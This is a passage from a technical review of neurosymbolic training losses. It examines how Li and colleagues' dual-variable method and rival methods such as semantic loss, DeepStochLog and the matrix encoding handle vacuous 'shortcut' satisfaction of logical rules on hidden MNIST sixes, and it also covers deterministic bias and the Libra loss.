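The penalty for violating the rule still has to be combined with the ordinary loss. Li and colleagues want to avoid choosing a fixed weight for this penalty, so they express the rule as a target distribution, as cross-entropy does with labels. Cross-entropy compares the network's distribution over answers with a target that puts all its probability on the correct label. Their loss compares a distribution over the rule's violation, z, with a target that puts all its probability on zero.

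The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Li and colleagues apply it to the answer and the violation jointly. By the rules of probability, this joint divergence splits into the ordinary loss on the answer and a new loss on the violation given the answer.

The target for z is a Dirac delta, a distribution with all its probability at zero. The network's distribution for z is a truncated normal, a bell curve cut off below zero because a violation cannot be negative. The curve is centred on the cost S, and its standard deviation δ is also learned during training. Li and colleagues justify treating z as random by pointing to randomness in training, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step.

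The new loss measures how little probability density the bell curve has at zero. Apart from a constant it is

log δ + S²/(2δ²) + log Φ(S/δ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The S² term penalises violation more heavily when δ is small, while log δ penalises a large δ. A rule that the network often breaks therefore gets a large variance and a weak push, and the push becomes stronger as the violations shrink. Primal-dual training behaves differently, since its multiplier keeps growing for as long as the rule stays broken.

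The variance applies to the rule as a whole. Within a single "or" clause, it scales the gradients for all the literals by the same factor, so only the "or" weights affect whether the network learns to satisfy the clause through "not P" or through Q.

### The training loop

Training begins with random network parameters, equal weights and δ = 1. Each round then has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of examples and compute the ordinary loss and the cost of the rule.
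2. Move the network's parameters down the gradient of the combined loss.
3. Set the variance δ² directly from the costs in the batch, but never below 0.01.
4. Move the "and" weights up the gradient.
5. Move the "or" weights down the gradient.

Step 3 updates δ directly instead of by gradient descent, which Li and colleagues warn could make training cycle. To derive the update, they drop the term log Φ(S/δ) from the loss. This term is never positive, so the rest is an upper bound on the loss, and it is lowest when δ² equals the average of the squared costs. However, their text and pseudocode both set δ² to the average of the costs themselves. The squares do appear in their appendix, in an expression for the exact optimum.

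The difference affects how strongly the loss pushes the model to satisfy the rule. If every example in a batch has the same cost, the printed update gives a strength of 1.3 at a cost of 0.845 and 2.9 at a cost of 0.1. Averaging the squares would give 1.5 and 12.9. The printed update therefore pushes much less when the rule is close to holding.

The pseudocode also doesn't specify how the weights stay positive and add up to 1. No cost is negative, so plain gradient descent would lower every "or" weight. The method therefore needs another step that rescales the weights.

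A more important question is whether each image has its own weights. Li and colleagues write that the dual variables learn how the rule can hold "for each data point", but their pseudocode indexes only the costs by data point, not the weights. A single pair of weights for all images could not record that the rule should hold through Q for a 6 and through "not P" for a 3. It would also favour the shortcut more strongly. Suppose the rule applies to all images, a tenth of them are sixes like the one in the example, and the rest have p = 0.02 and q = 0.01. The average cost of "not P" is then 0.09, compared with 0.99 for Q.

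### Three theorems

Li and colleagues prove three results about the method. None of them excludes shortcut satisfaction.

Once the weights have converged, each clause's loss is the smallest loss among its literals. The rule's loss is the largest among its clauses, and it is zero exactly when the rule holds. For the rule about sixes, the converged loss is min(p, 1 − q). This equals one minus max(1 − p, q), the rule's Gödel truth value, so minimising the loss is the same as maximising the truth value under an older fuzzy operator.

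| Network's output on a 6 | p | q | Cost of "not P" | Cost of Q | Converged weight goes to | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Q | 0 |
| Vacuous | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | "not P" | 0 |
| Both literals hold | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | either | 0 |
| Rule broken | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | either | 1 |
| Unlabelled 6 in the example | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.99 | "not P" | 0.7 |

The theorem implies that the shortcut is optimal for the rule, because this vacuous solution and the correct one both have the lowest possible loss. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) similarly describes shortcuts in general as assignments that satisfy every rule but that the rules' author did not intend.

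The table also shows that the weights are limited as an explanation. Li and colleagues interpret the average weight on a literal as an estimate of the probability that the rule holds because of it. But converged weights identify the literal with the lowest cost, which is the wrong one when the network satisfies the rule vacuously on a 6. When both literals hold, every choice of weights gives the same cost.

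Rule α entails rule β if β holds whenever α does. The second theorem, on monotonicity, states that α entails β exactly when the loss for α is at least as large as the loss for β for every possible output of the network. For instance, "v is at most 3" entails "v is at most 5", so its loss is never smaller. Li and colleagues value this property because a network rarely satisfies a rule completely, so partial progress should also lower the loss in a meaningful way.

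Monotonicity compares two rules on the same output, so it does not address shortcuts, which involve two different outputs under the same rule. The intended reading of a 6, "P and Q", entails the rule. On the unlabelled 6, its loss is max(0.3, 0.99) = 0.99, while the rule's loss is 0.7. "Not P" also entails the rule, and its loss is also 0.7. Both results are consistent with the theorem, so the theorem does not lead the network towards the intended reading.

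As stated, the theorem is also too general. Consider two ways of writing the same condition:

- (v ≤ 0 or v ≥ 10) and (v ≤ −5 or v ≥ 5)
- v ≤ −5 or v ≥ 10.

Exactly the same numbers satisfy both versions, so each entails the other and their costs should always be equal. But at v = 3, the clauses of the first version have costs min(3, 7) = 3 and min(8, 2) = 2, which gives that version a cost of 3, while the second version has a cost of min(8, 7) = 7.

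The proof treats the cost of a rule as the distance from v to the nearest value that satisfies it. Here that value is 10, so the true distance is 7. The first version underestimates this distance because the nearest values that satisfy its two clauses lie in opposite directions from v. The argument works if the rule bounds each quantity from one side only, as "not P or Q" does with p and q, but it can fail if the rule bounds the same quantity from both sides. One half of the theorem holds in every case, namely that α entails β if the cost of α is never lower than the cost of β.

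The third theorem, on convergence, bounds the expected squared slope of a smoothed version of the loss. The bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as many steps reduce it to about a tenth, which corresponds to a slope about a third as large. The detailed version in the appendix has an extra term for the error in the variance update, and taking more steps does not remove this term.

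A small slope means that training is close to a stationary point, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss. Li and colleagues describe the network and the variance as players in a game, and note that every local equilibrium of this game is a stationary point but some stationary points are not equilibria. The theorem does not determine which stationary point training will reach. If a network makes P false on every image and the "or" weight has moved entirely to "not P", the rule adds nothing to the loss and no longer affects how the network learns Q. Training can converge to this point and still be consistent with the theorem.

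### The unlabelled six under learned weights

So if the method avoids the shortcut, it does so because of the path training takes. Li and colleagues do not analyse this path, but for the unlabelled 6 it is simple enough to calculate by hand.

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.01, "not P" has a loss of 0.7 and Q has a loss of 0.99. Descent on the "or" weights therefore moves weight to "not P", the literal with the lower loss. The looser constants from the DL2 example, 0.05 and 0.95, change the losses to 0.65 and 0.94 but leave the difference at 0.29. Weight moves towards Q only if p + q is greater than 1, the same condition under which semantic loss pushes Q's probability harder than P's. For q = 0.01, this requires p to exceed 0.99, so the first steps of training go in the wrong direction here too.

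At first, with equal weights, both probabilities get an equal push, but softmax again makes the network's score for Q much less responsive. The push on P's score is 21 times the push on Q's, compared with 30 times under semantic loss.

The two methods act differently on Q once P has fallen. Semantic loss pushes Q in proportion to p, so its push fades as P becomes false. In the weighted average, the push on Q depends on Q's weight, not on p. As long as Q has some weight, a false P does not bring the average to zero, and the rule keeps raising Q. The table shows how far Q rises if only the rule acts, the two scores move independently, and the weights stay at one half.

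| Value to which P has fallen | Q under semantic loss | Q under fixed equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.999 |

This is an advantage over semantic loss, but it comes late. While P falls from 0.7 to 0.1, Q hardly changes and the weights move towards "not P". If the weights have the same step size as the scores, all the weight is on "not P" before Q reaches 0.011. The weights would have to move several hundred times more slowly than the scores to leave Q enough weight until its probability reaches one half.

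These figures illustrate the race but don't predict its outcome in a real network, where one change to the parameters alters the scores of many images at once. They suggest that the relative speed of the weights is a critical setting. For this task, Li and colleagues list a step size of 0.001 for the network but none for the weights.

Weights that stay equal for a long time also cause a problem, because they push Q up on every image the rule applies to, including threes and sevens. The ordinary loss can correct this on labelled images, but on an unlabelled, badly written 4, only what the network has learned from other fours opposes the push towards "6".

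The labelled nines also affect the outcome, because they raise P on turned sixes. If they keep p above 1 − q for long enough, the weight moves to Q and the rule begins to train the network as intended. A network that already recognises nines very confidently when the rule is introduced should therefore be more likely to reach this point than one that learns nines and the rule together.

By the same reasoning, the weights can help tell a 6 from a badly written 4 only if the two images differ in p or q at some point in training, because the weights respond only to the costs, which depend only on p and q. If each image has its own weights, they also reflect earlier values of p and q. An image whose p rises again whenever the network trains on nines will build up a different weight from one whose p falls steadily. The information that separates the two images still comes from the labels, and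 the weights can preserve it only if training supplies it early enough.

The evidence is mixed on whether this happens in practice. Li and colleagues report that their network learned to recognise the sixes, but Takemura and Inoue trained it for fewer rounds and found that it recognised none.

### Limitations that Li and colleagues acknowledge

One of the two limitations Li and colleagues name is that they use the Dirac delta as the target for every rule. They leave open when this works well and whether another distribution would be better. The delta treats any violation as an error, which suits the rule that no digit is both a 3 and an 8, but is less suitable for "all ravens are black", because a white raven is a genuine exception. The learned variance reduces the pressure to satisfy a rule that is often broken, but the target is still perfect satisfaction.

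The method is also limited by the quality of the rules people write for it. Li and colleagues suggest combining it with methods that derive rules from data. A better rule could help against shortcuts if it excluded the unwanted assignment, but they do not say this. They conclude that the encoding avoids shortcut satisfaction "at large", but the theorems do not establish this, so the claim rests on their experiments.

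## Tests of the dual-variable method

Li and colleagues tested their method on four tasks. They reported results for the two halves of the rule separately only in the task with the unlabelled sixes, so that task is the only direct test of whether the method prevents shortcut satisfaction.

### The hidden 6

Li and colleagues used the MNIST data and the rule described earlier, with labels for every digit except 6. The network was LeNet-5, a small, long-established design for reading digits. They trained it for 60 epochs (passes through the training data) in batches of 128 images and averaged the results of five runs.

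For comparison, the researchers trained the same network without the rule and with five older ways of using it: semantic loss, DL2, two versions of the primal-dual method of Nandwani and colleagues, and DeepProbLog, a programming language in which a neural network supplies the probabilities of facts in a logic program. They then tested every network, without further training, on USPS, a collection of handwritten digits from American mail.

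In the table, accuracy covers all ten digits and the other columns cover only the sixes. P is again "the turned image is a 9" and Q is "the image is a 6". All figures are percentages. Where the figure for Q is 0, the figure for "not P" is also the rate at which the whole rule held.

| Method | MNIST accuracy | "Not P" | Q | USPS accuracy | "Not P" | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89.4 | 27.4 | 0.0 | 75.4 | 81.1 | 0.0 |
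| Semantic loss | 85.5 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 48.7 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| DeepProbLog | 88.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 25.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Primal-dual, version 1 | 89.2 | 44.2 | 0.0 | 73.7 | 87.0 | 0.0 |
| Primal-dual, version 2 | 89.3 | 63.1 | 0.0 | 74.3 | 87.6 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 69.9 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| Dual variables | 98.8 | 49.7 | 97.7 | 80.2 | 90.5 | 75.2 |

The network without the rule scored 89.4%, which is about what a network gets if it reads nine digits almost perfectly and never answers "6". According to *The Use of Unlabeled Data in Predictive Modeling* (2007), 5,918 of MNIST's 60,000 images are sixes, just under one in ten. If the test images have the same mix, a network that misses every 6 can't score above 90.1%, so a score of 89.4% means it read about 99% of the other digits correctly.

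None of the older methods improved on that. DL2 made the rule hold on 91.3% of the sixes, but, as with semantic loss, only because P was false. With dual variables, the network recognised 97.7% of the sixes, and Li and colleagues describe its overall accuracy as comparable to that of a network trained with every label.

In the successful network, P was still false for half of the sixes. The rule held on 98.9% of them, "not P" on 49.7% and Q on 97.7%, so both literals must have held on 48.5%. On another 49.2%, the network classified the original image as a 6 and the turned image as a 9, which is the intended assignment. Without the rule, the network classified 72.6% of the turned sixes as 9s, but after training with the rule it did so for only 50.3%. Training with the rule therefore taught the network Q but also made P true less often, as the calculation for the unlabelled 6 would suggest.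 This did not harm recognition of the sixes themselves, which was about 98% whether or not the network classified the turned image as a 9.

On USPS, the network with dual variables reached 80.2%, close to the 82.1% of a reference network trained with all the labels, and it recognised 75.2% of the sixes. The satisfaction rate is nearly useless here. Even the network without the rule satisfied it on 81.1% of the USPS sixes, because it rarely classified a rotated 6 as a 9. The network with dual variables satisfied the rule on 98.8% of them but, by the same subtraction as before, produced the intended assignment on only 8.3%.

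Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about the dual variables. All the other digits kept their labels, so every unlabelled training image was a 6. A cruder loss that pushed every unlabelled image towards "6" would also pass this test, but it would fail if the unlabelled images included fours. Li and colleagues also changed both the learned weights and the learned variance at once, and report no run with the weights fixed at one half. Such a run could have done well too, given how far fixed equal weights raised Q in the earlier calculation.

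### Formulas, distances and photographs

The other three tasks have more complicated rules, and semantic loss and DeepProbLog drop out because both have to account for every satisfying assignment.

In the first task, the network reads a handwritten formula symbol by symbol, and a program then calculates the result. The dataset has 10,000 training formulas and 2,000 test formulas. The rule forbids two operators in a row, as in "3 + × 9". Li and colleagues tried two splits of the training data, one with 2% labelled and 80% unlabelled, and one with 5% labelled and 20% unlabelled.

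The distance task uses graphs with 15 points. The network receives the whole graph and predicts the shortest distance from one point to each of the others, under the rules of symmetry and the triangle inequality. The CIFAR-100 task uses 10,000 labelled and 30,000 unlabelled photographs, three standard networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet100) and the rule that each superclass must have a probability of 0 or 1.

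The table gives accuracy followed by the satisfaction rate, both in per cent. For distances, it gives mean squared error (lower is better) instead of accuracy.

| Method | Formulas, 2% labelled | Formulas, 5% labelled | Distances | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 57.4 / 64.0 | 75.6 / 81.5 | 8.90 / 43.9 | 51.0 / 63.0 | 46.6 / 48.5 | 36.2 / 39.7 |
| Primal-dual, version 1 | 62.1 / 63.2 | 76.5 / 78.6 | not applicable | 46.7 / 57.7 | 52.7 / 63.9 | 42.3 / 53.5 |
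| Primal-dual, version 2 | 62.5 / 62.5 | 76.4 / 78.4 | 9.11 / 46.1 | 46.9 / 57.5 | 54.2 / 69.2 | 42.4 / 54.9 |
| DL2 | 62.9 / 57.5 | 79.3 / 86.6 | 14.21 / 65.3 | 32.6 / 31.2 | 45.3 / 78.4 | 40.8 / 62.2 |
| Dual variables | 65.1 / 82.4 | 79.5 / 92.8 | 7.09 / 69.0 | 53.4 / 81.1 | 56.0 / 87.2 | 51.4 / 88.2 |

The dual-variable method comes first in every column, sometimes by very little. With 5% of the formulas labelled, it beats DL2 by 0.2 points in accuracy and 6.2 points in satisfaction. The largest gain over training without the rule, 15.2 points on DenseNet100, is hard to interpret because Li and colleagues trained the network without the rule by basic gradient descent and all the others with Adam. The gain over the better of the two primal-dual versions, which also used Adam, is 9 points. The method adds between 2% and 8% to the training time per epoch on CIFAR-100.

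These results are good evidence that the method is useful, but they include only total rule satisfaction and accuracy or error. They don't show how the networks satisfied the rules, and each rule can be satisfied through shortcuts.

The formula rule requires, for every pair of neighbouring symbols, either that their probabilities of being digits add up to 2 or that their probabilities of being operators add up to 1. A network that reads every symbol as a digit always satisfies it, and so does one that gives every symbol a 50% chance of being an operator. A satisfaction rate of 92.8% can therefore include any amount of either shortcut. The share of real operators that the network reads as operators would separate these cases, but the paper does not report it.

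DL2's results show that rule satisfaction and accuracy are only loosely connected. With 2% of the formulas labelled, DL2 satisfied the rule less often than the network without DL2 but calculated more results correctly. On the distance task, it satisfied the rules far more often than that network (65.3% against 43.9%), but its squared error was 60% higher. A shortcut would be expected to produce this pattern, but overfitting could also produce it. Li and colleagues suspect overfitting because the older methods had almost no training error.

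They also tested whether the benefit of a rule carries over to a different collection of photographs. They trained two networks on 3,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled images from CIFAR-10, one with a rule that the probabilities of "machine" and "animal" must each be 0 or 1 and one without it, and then tested both on STL10. The rule raised accuracy from 65.8% to 68.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 32.6% to 35.4% on STL10. The rule gave a similar small gain on both collections, but both networks were only about half as accurate on STL10.

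### The re-run of 2026

In July 2026, Takemura and Inoue published a comparison that includes the dual-variable method, based on the code that Li and colleagues had released. Each training example had three images: a labelled digit other than 6, an unlabelled 6, and the same 6 turned by 180 degrees. They used 10,000 examples, trained for 5 epochs and averaged ten runs. They then repeated the experiment with 6 and 9 swapped, hiding the labels of the nines and supplying the rule that if the turned image is a 6, the original is a 9.

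Takemura and Inoue included semantic loss, DeepProbLog, and three systems that Li and colleagues had not tested. Logic Tensor Networks evaluate rules with fuzzy logic. NeurASP passes a network's outputs to a solver that lists every consistent solution of a logic program. DeepStochLog writes the rules as a grammar whose steps have probabilities. "Matrix encoding" in the table is Takemura and Inoue's own method.

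| Method | Hidden 6: accuracy | "Not P" | Q | Hidden 9: accuracy | "Not P" | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 88.4 | 33.0 | 0.0 | 88.1 | 18.1 | 0.0 |
| Semantic loss | 76.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 77.2 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepProbLog | 87.2 | 93.7 | 0.0 | 87.3 | 31.2 | 0.0 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 60.5 | 99.6 | 7.8 | 59.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| NeurASP | 87.6 | 98.8 | 0.0 | 87.4 | 99.3 | 0.0 |
| Dual variables | 83.5 | 96.9 | 0.0 | 83.4 | 98.3 | 0.0 |
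| DeepStochLog | 97.0 | 35.0 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 99.0 | 96.2 |
| Matrix encoding | 96.7 | 77.7 | 92.3 | 93.7 | 97.9 | 65.6 |

The dual-variable method recognised none of the sixes or nines. It satisfied the rule by denying the condition on 96.9% of the sixes and 98.3% of the nines. Its accuracy on the labelled digits was about five points lower than without the rule. One possible reason is that lowering the network's output for "9" on turned sixes also made it miss real nines, but Takemura and Inoue do not break the errors down by digit.

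The two papers disagree only about the dual variables. They agree about the older methods, and in both papers semantic loss and DeepProbLog never recognised a 6. *Towards Neurosymbolic Reasoning that Mitigates Shortcut Reasoning* also reports, from controlled experiments, that models trained on "not P or Q" tend to satisfy "not P" at the expense of Q.

### Why the two results differ

Chance does not explain the difference between the two set-ups. The method worked in all five runs of the one that averaged 97.7%, since a single run at zero would have held the average to 80% or less. It failed in all ten runs of the other set-up, which averaged 0.0%.

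| | Li and colleagues | Takemura and Inoue |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | MNIST without the labels for 6 | 10,000 examples of three images each |
| Epochs | 60 | 5 |
| Batch size | 128 | 32 where the code allowed it |
| Optimiser and step size | Adam, 0.001 | Adam, 0.001 |
| Runs | 5 | 10 |
| Hidden sixes recognised | 97.7% | 0.0% |

The most obvious difference is the length of training. If Li and colleagues used all 60,000 training images, they updated their network about 28,000 times, compared with about 1,600 in the re-run. The difference could matter for this method in particular. In the calculation with fixed equal weights, Q hardly moves until P has fallen to a few per cent, and then rises quickly. A run that stopped before Q rose would look exactly like the re-run, with "not P" near 100% and Q at zero. Li and colleagues also describe the weights on the sixes as converging gradually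 to the intended values.

But if the weights had already moved to "not P", Q would also stay at zero after 60 epochs. The published averages from the end of training are consistent with both accounts. The weights at the end of the fifth epoch would distinguish the two.

The two experiments also differ, less visibly, in the number of labelled nines, which keep P high on turned sixes. MNIST has 5,949 nines and 5,918 sixes, so Li and colleagues had about one labelled 9 for every unlabelled 6. In the re-run, every example contains an unlabelled 6, but only about one in nine contains a labelled 9, assuming that Takemura and Inoue drew the labelled digits evenly. The labelled nines therefore had several times less influence relative to the rule, though the exact ratio depends on how each program averages its losses. If the nines decide the race between P and Q, this difference alone could reverse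 the outcome, however long the training lasts.

Changing one factor at a time would settle the question, for instance by training for 60 epochs on the re-run's data or by removing most of the nines from the original data. Neither paper does this, and no later run appears to have done so. An error in adapting the released code to the new data format is also possible.

The re-run refutes the broader claim that the encoding itself avoids shortcut satisfaction, but not the 2023 figures, because it did not repeat the conditions that produced them. A user who adds dual variables to a new task cannot assume that they will work, and the overall satisfaction rate will not reveal a failure. The short training cannot fully explain the method's failure, since DeepStochLog and the matrix encoding learned the hidden 6 from the same examples in the same five epochs.

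### Rules as a matrix

The matrix encoding comes from an earlier paper, *Differentiable Logic Programming for Distant Supervision* (Takemura and Inoue, 2024), which puts both the network's outputs and the logic program into matrices. Matrix arithmetic then evaluates the rules, so training needs no separate solver. Each basic statement about a particular image, called a ground atom, has its own place in the matrix and corresponds to one output of the network.

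The 2026 paper writes prohibitions in the same form as other rules, so that one matrix can hold both. For the hidden 6, the rule is:

z if the turned image is a 9, and the image is not a 6, and z is false.

The rule uses an extra statement z, which has no meaning of its own, to forbid the case where the turned image is a 9 but the original image is not a 6. In that case, z cannot be false, because the rule would make it true. It cannot be true either, because the only rule that could support it requires it to be false. The program therefore has no consistent solution.

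To evaluate the conditions of a rule, the encoding uses the Łukasiewicz "and", with some additional limits on the values. For n conditions with truth values w₁, …, wₙ, the formula is

max(0, w₁ + … + wₙ − (n − 1)).

If we ignore z, the truth value of the forbidden combination "P and not Q" is max(0, p + (1 − q) − 1) = max(0, p − q). For the unlabelled 6 with p = 0.7 and q = 0.01, this value is 0.69, the same as the Łukasiewicz loss calculated earlier.

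Training that lowers this value pushes P down and Q up with equal strength. After softmax, the push on P's score is 21 times the push on Q's, as with equal dual weights. The push also stops when p falls to q. If the rule were the only influence and the two scores moved independently, both probabilities would end up at about 0.02, and the network would not learn the 6. The formula alone therefore gives the matrix encoding no advantage at the start. Something else must keep P above Q for long enough, most likely the labelled nines.

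Over ten runs, the method recognised an average of 92.3% of the hidden sixes and 65.6% of the hidden nines. Takemura and Inoue do not report the spread, so the 65.6% could reflect ten mediocre runs or about seven good ones and three failures. The difference matters when choosing a method, because one that occasionally fails outright needs a check after every run.

Performance was much weaker on USPS, where the method recognised 42.4% of the sixes and 19.4% of the nines. With the 6 hidden, its overall accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 70.3% without the rule. With the 9 hidden, it was 72.2%, below the 75.9% the network reached without any rule.

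### One output per atom

Takemura and Inoue offer two explanations for the success on MNIST. One is that their encoding requires every atom to be nearly true or nearly false, so a network can satisfy the rule only by classifying the digit. This doesn't follow from the formula. If p and q are both 0, both atoms are completely false, which meets the requirement, and the truth value of the forbidden combination is 0, so the network satisfies the rule vacuously.

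Their own figures also count against it. The network trained with the matrix encoding denied the condition on 77.7% of the sixes and 97.9% of the nines, so it could have produced the intended assignment, with both P and Q true, on at most 22.3% of the sixes and 2.1% of the nines. It learned much of what the hidden digit looks like, but it usually satisfied both literals, not-P and Q, instead of recognising the turned digit and drawing the conclusion.

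The other explanation is the one-to-one match between outputs and atoms. When a rule fails, the gradient goes directly to the predictions that made it fail, whereas a fuzzy rule can be partly true without the network clearly predicting any one digit. In the same comparison, however, NeurASP also has one output per atom but recognised none of the hidden digits. DeepStochLog, which Takemura and Inoue place in a different group, recognised 97.7% of the sixes and 96.2% of the nines, both more than the matrix encoding. One output per atom is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to avoid the shortcut.

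Takemura and Inoue acknowledge both exceptions. They conclude that the match between outputs and atoms has to be combined with continuous optimisation, which NeurASP lacks because its solver works through discrete solutions. Continuous optimisation is not enough alone, since semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks have it and fail. But the matrix encoding is the only system in the comparison that combines the two, so the evidence for the combination is a single case. Their conclusion also doesn't explain DeepStochLog's better results, apart from a brief remark that it succeeds through "probabilistic exploration". The match between outputs and atoms explains the results of their digit-sum experiments somewhat better.

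How they wrote the rule for each system may matter more than the systems themselves. In the printed part of the DeepStochLog program, the result is X if the upright image is an X and the turned image is any digit. Since the turned image always counts as some digit, the probability of the result 6 depends only on the probability that the upright image is a 6. If training queried this program for a 6 on each unlabelled image, the query would in effect supply the missing label.

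The printed excerpt does not include the query used in training. The DeepProbLog excerpt would reveal the label in the same way, yet DeepProbLog recognised no sixes, so either the queries differed or the omitted parts of the programs matter. The rates for the rotated images are also hard to interpret. With the 6 hidden, DeepStochLog's rate for "not P" was 35.0%, close to the 33.0% without a rule, as expected if the rotated image had no influence. With the 9 hidden, the rate rose from 18.1% to 99.0%, which a lack of influence cannot explain. Until someone runs all the systems with rules shown to be equivalent, DeepStochLog's success is weak evidence that grammars resist the shortcut.

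## Committing to one satisfying assignment without evidence

In the cases so far, one satisfying assignment was right for each image and the network predicted another. A different fault occurs when the available information doesn't determine which assignment is right. Suppose an image shows a traffic light through fog, and the only other information is the rule that red and green are never on together. "Only red", "only green" and "neither" all satisfy the rule. A network that predicts with certainty that green is off may be correct, but neither the image nor the rule justifies that certainty. Deterministic bias is the tendency of a training loss to produce this kind of unjustified certainty.

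In vacuous satisfaction, the network predicts that a true condition is false, whereas deterministic bias is unjustified confidence and can occur even when the prediction is correct. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires formally define a loss and a model as biased together if training drives the model's probability to 0 or 1. This definition is too broad because it also covers an ordinary classifier that becomes certain of a correct label. It should also require that no evidence supports the certainty.

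### Not both red and green

The traffic light example comes from *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini et al., 2024). The network assigns probability r to the red light being on and g to the green light being on, and treats the two as independent. The rule that they are not both on therefore holds with probability 1 − rg, and the semantic loss is −ln(1 − rg). This is zero only if r = 0 or g = 0, so the network satisfies the rule completely only when it assigns probability 1 to one particular light being off.

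That excludes some reasonable beliefs. Someone who knows only the rule might give each of the three allowed cases a probability of 1/3. Each light is then on with probability 1/3, but independent outputs with these values put a probability of 1/9 on the forbidden case, "both on". An even split between "only red" and "only green" requires r = g = 0.5, which puts a larger probability, 1/4, on "both on" and gives a loss of 0.29.

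Training resolves the matter by whatever small lead one light happens to have. Take r = 0.8 and g = 0.6. The loss pushes the score for red down with a strength of 0.18 and the score for green down with 0.37, so the light with the lower probability falls twice as fast. If only the rule acts and the steps are small, training follows this path:

| Stage | r | g | Probability that the rule holds |
|---|---|---|---|
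| Start | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Later | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Later still | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.998 |

Training rules out green first only because of its starting value. But the loss never raises either probability, and with enough training the probability of red also falls, which leaves "neither" as the assignment.

The rule about sixes has the same problem. Suppose an image is a 6 with probability 0.7 and otherwise a 4 that does not turn into a 9. P and Q are then both true or both false, so the rule is certain to hold. But independent outputs with the accurate values p = q = 0.7 assign probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to the forbidden case, so the network incurs a loss of 0.24 even though both values are accurate.

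### Implicants

Van Krieken and colleagues generalise the example using implicants, a notion from the logic of circuits. An implicant of a rule assigns truth values to some or all of its statements so that the rule holds whatever the values of the rest. "Red is off" is an implicant of the traffic-light rule because the rule then holds whether green is on or off. The rule has five implicants: "red is off", "green is off" and the three complete assignments that satisfy it.

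Their theorem states that an independent distribution satisfies a rule with probability 1 exactly when the statements it is certain about form an implicant. This is because independent outputs give nonzero probability to every way of filling in the uncertain statements. If one of these ways broke the rule, the rule would hold with probability less than 1.

How much certainty a loss demands depends on the rule. For "not P or Q", the network only needs to be certain of "not P" or of Q. The rule "exactly one of a and b" has no implicant shorter than a complete assignment, so the network must be certain whether each statement is true. Gradient descent also has no path between this rule's two solutions along which the loss stays at zero. At the halfway point, where both probabilities are 0.5, the loss is 0.69. The same is true of the digit sums, since each pair of digits that adds up to 3 is a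 separate solution. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that the loss is convex, and so free of such barriers, only if the rule is equivalent to literals joined by "and", which amounts to a set of labels.

Conditioning the outputs on the rule afterwards, by removing the forbidden case and rescaling the rest, gives each allowed case a probability of exactly one third when r = g = 0.5. This is a common objection, to which Van Krieken and colleagues reply that the loss moves the outputs away from those values. By the time r is 0.20 and g is 0.01, conditioning changes almost nothing, because the forbidden case has a probability of only 0.002.

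Among the fuzzy operators, the product and Gödel versions of "or" require the same certainty. The Łukasiewicz version does not, since min(1, 2 − r − g) is 1 whenever r + g is at most 1. Van Krieken and colleagues suggest this may be why it often works well in practice. For other purposes, though, its penalty vanishes too early. At r = g = 0.5, the rule counts as fully true, but independent outputs still assign 25% probability to "both on".

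One possible remedy is to give the network one output for each of the four combinations of lights, with a softmax over them, so that it can represent any belief about the two lights. Van Krieken and colleagues trained both this model and the independent one for 10,000 steps from starting points that put 70% on "both on". The independent models ended on the two lines r = 0 and g = 0, as the theorem predicts. The four-output models spread out over the allowed beliefs but gathered near the corners, where one case has nearly all the probability, so being able to represent uncertainty did not ensure that they kept it during training.

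### Winner takes all

This happens because of how softmax responds to a set of acceptable answers. *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning* (Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues, 2023) studies training data in which each input comes with several candidate labels. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the candidates' total probability. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires show that semantic loss is a special case in which the candidates are the satisfying assignments.

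A gradient step on the scores under this loss raises the score of an acceptable answer with probability pᵢ by pᵢ(1 − S)/S times the step size, where S is the total probability of the acceptable answers. The increase is proportional to pᵢ, so the most probable acceptable answer gains most. Suppose A and B are acceptable and C is not, with starting probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. With a step size of 1, the first step raises A's score by 0.3 and B's by 0.2, and lowers C's by 0.5. The second step raises A's by another 0.20 and B's by 0.12.

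| Loss | Step | A | B | C | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | start | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 1.50 |
| Usual | 1 | 0.425 | 0.256 | 0.318 | 1.66 |
| Usual | 2 | 0.499 | 0.278 | 0.223 | 1.79 |
| Libra | 1 | 0.491 | 0.327 | 0.182 | 1.50 |
| Libra | 2 | 0.572 | 0.381 | 0.047 | 1.50 |

B is still rising after two steps, but it is falling further behind A. The winner-take-all theorem states that, on a single training example, all the probability eventually goes to the acceptable answer that started with the highest probability. The only exception is an exact tie for the highest starting probability, which random starting values practically never produce. Zombori and colleagues prove this only for a one-layer network, but deeper networks behaved much the same in their experiments.

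Their remedy is the Libra loss in the lower rows of the table. For k acceptable answers it is

L = log(1 − S) − (1/k) Σ log pᵢ,

where the sum runs over the acceptable answers. Its push on the score of each of them is always 1/k, whatever their probabilities, so the ratios between them stay fixed. They also prove that, in the one-layer case, any loss with this property that depends only on the acceptable probabilities, and treats all answers alike, must be a function of the Libra loss.

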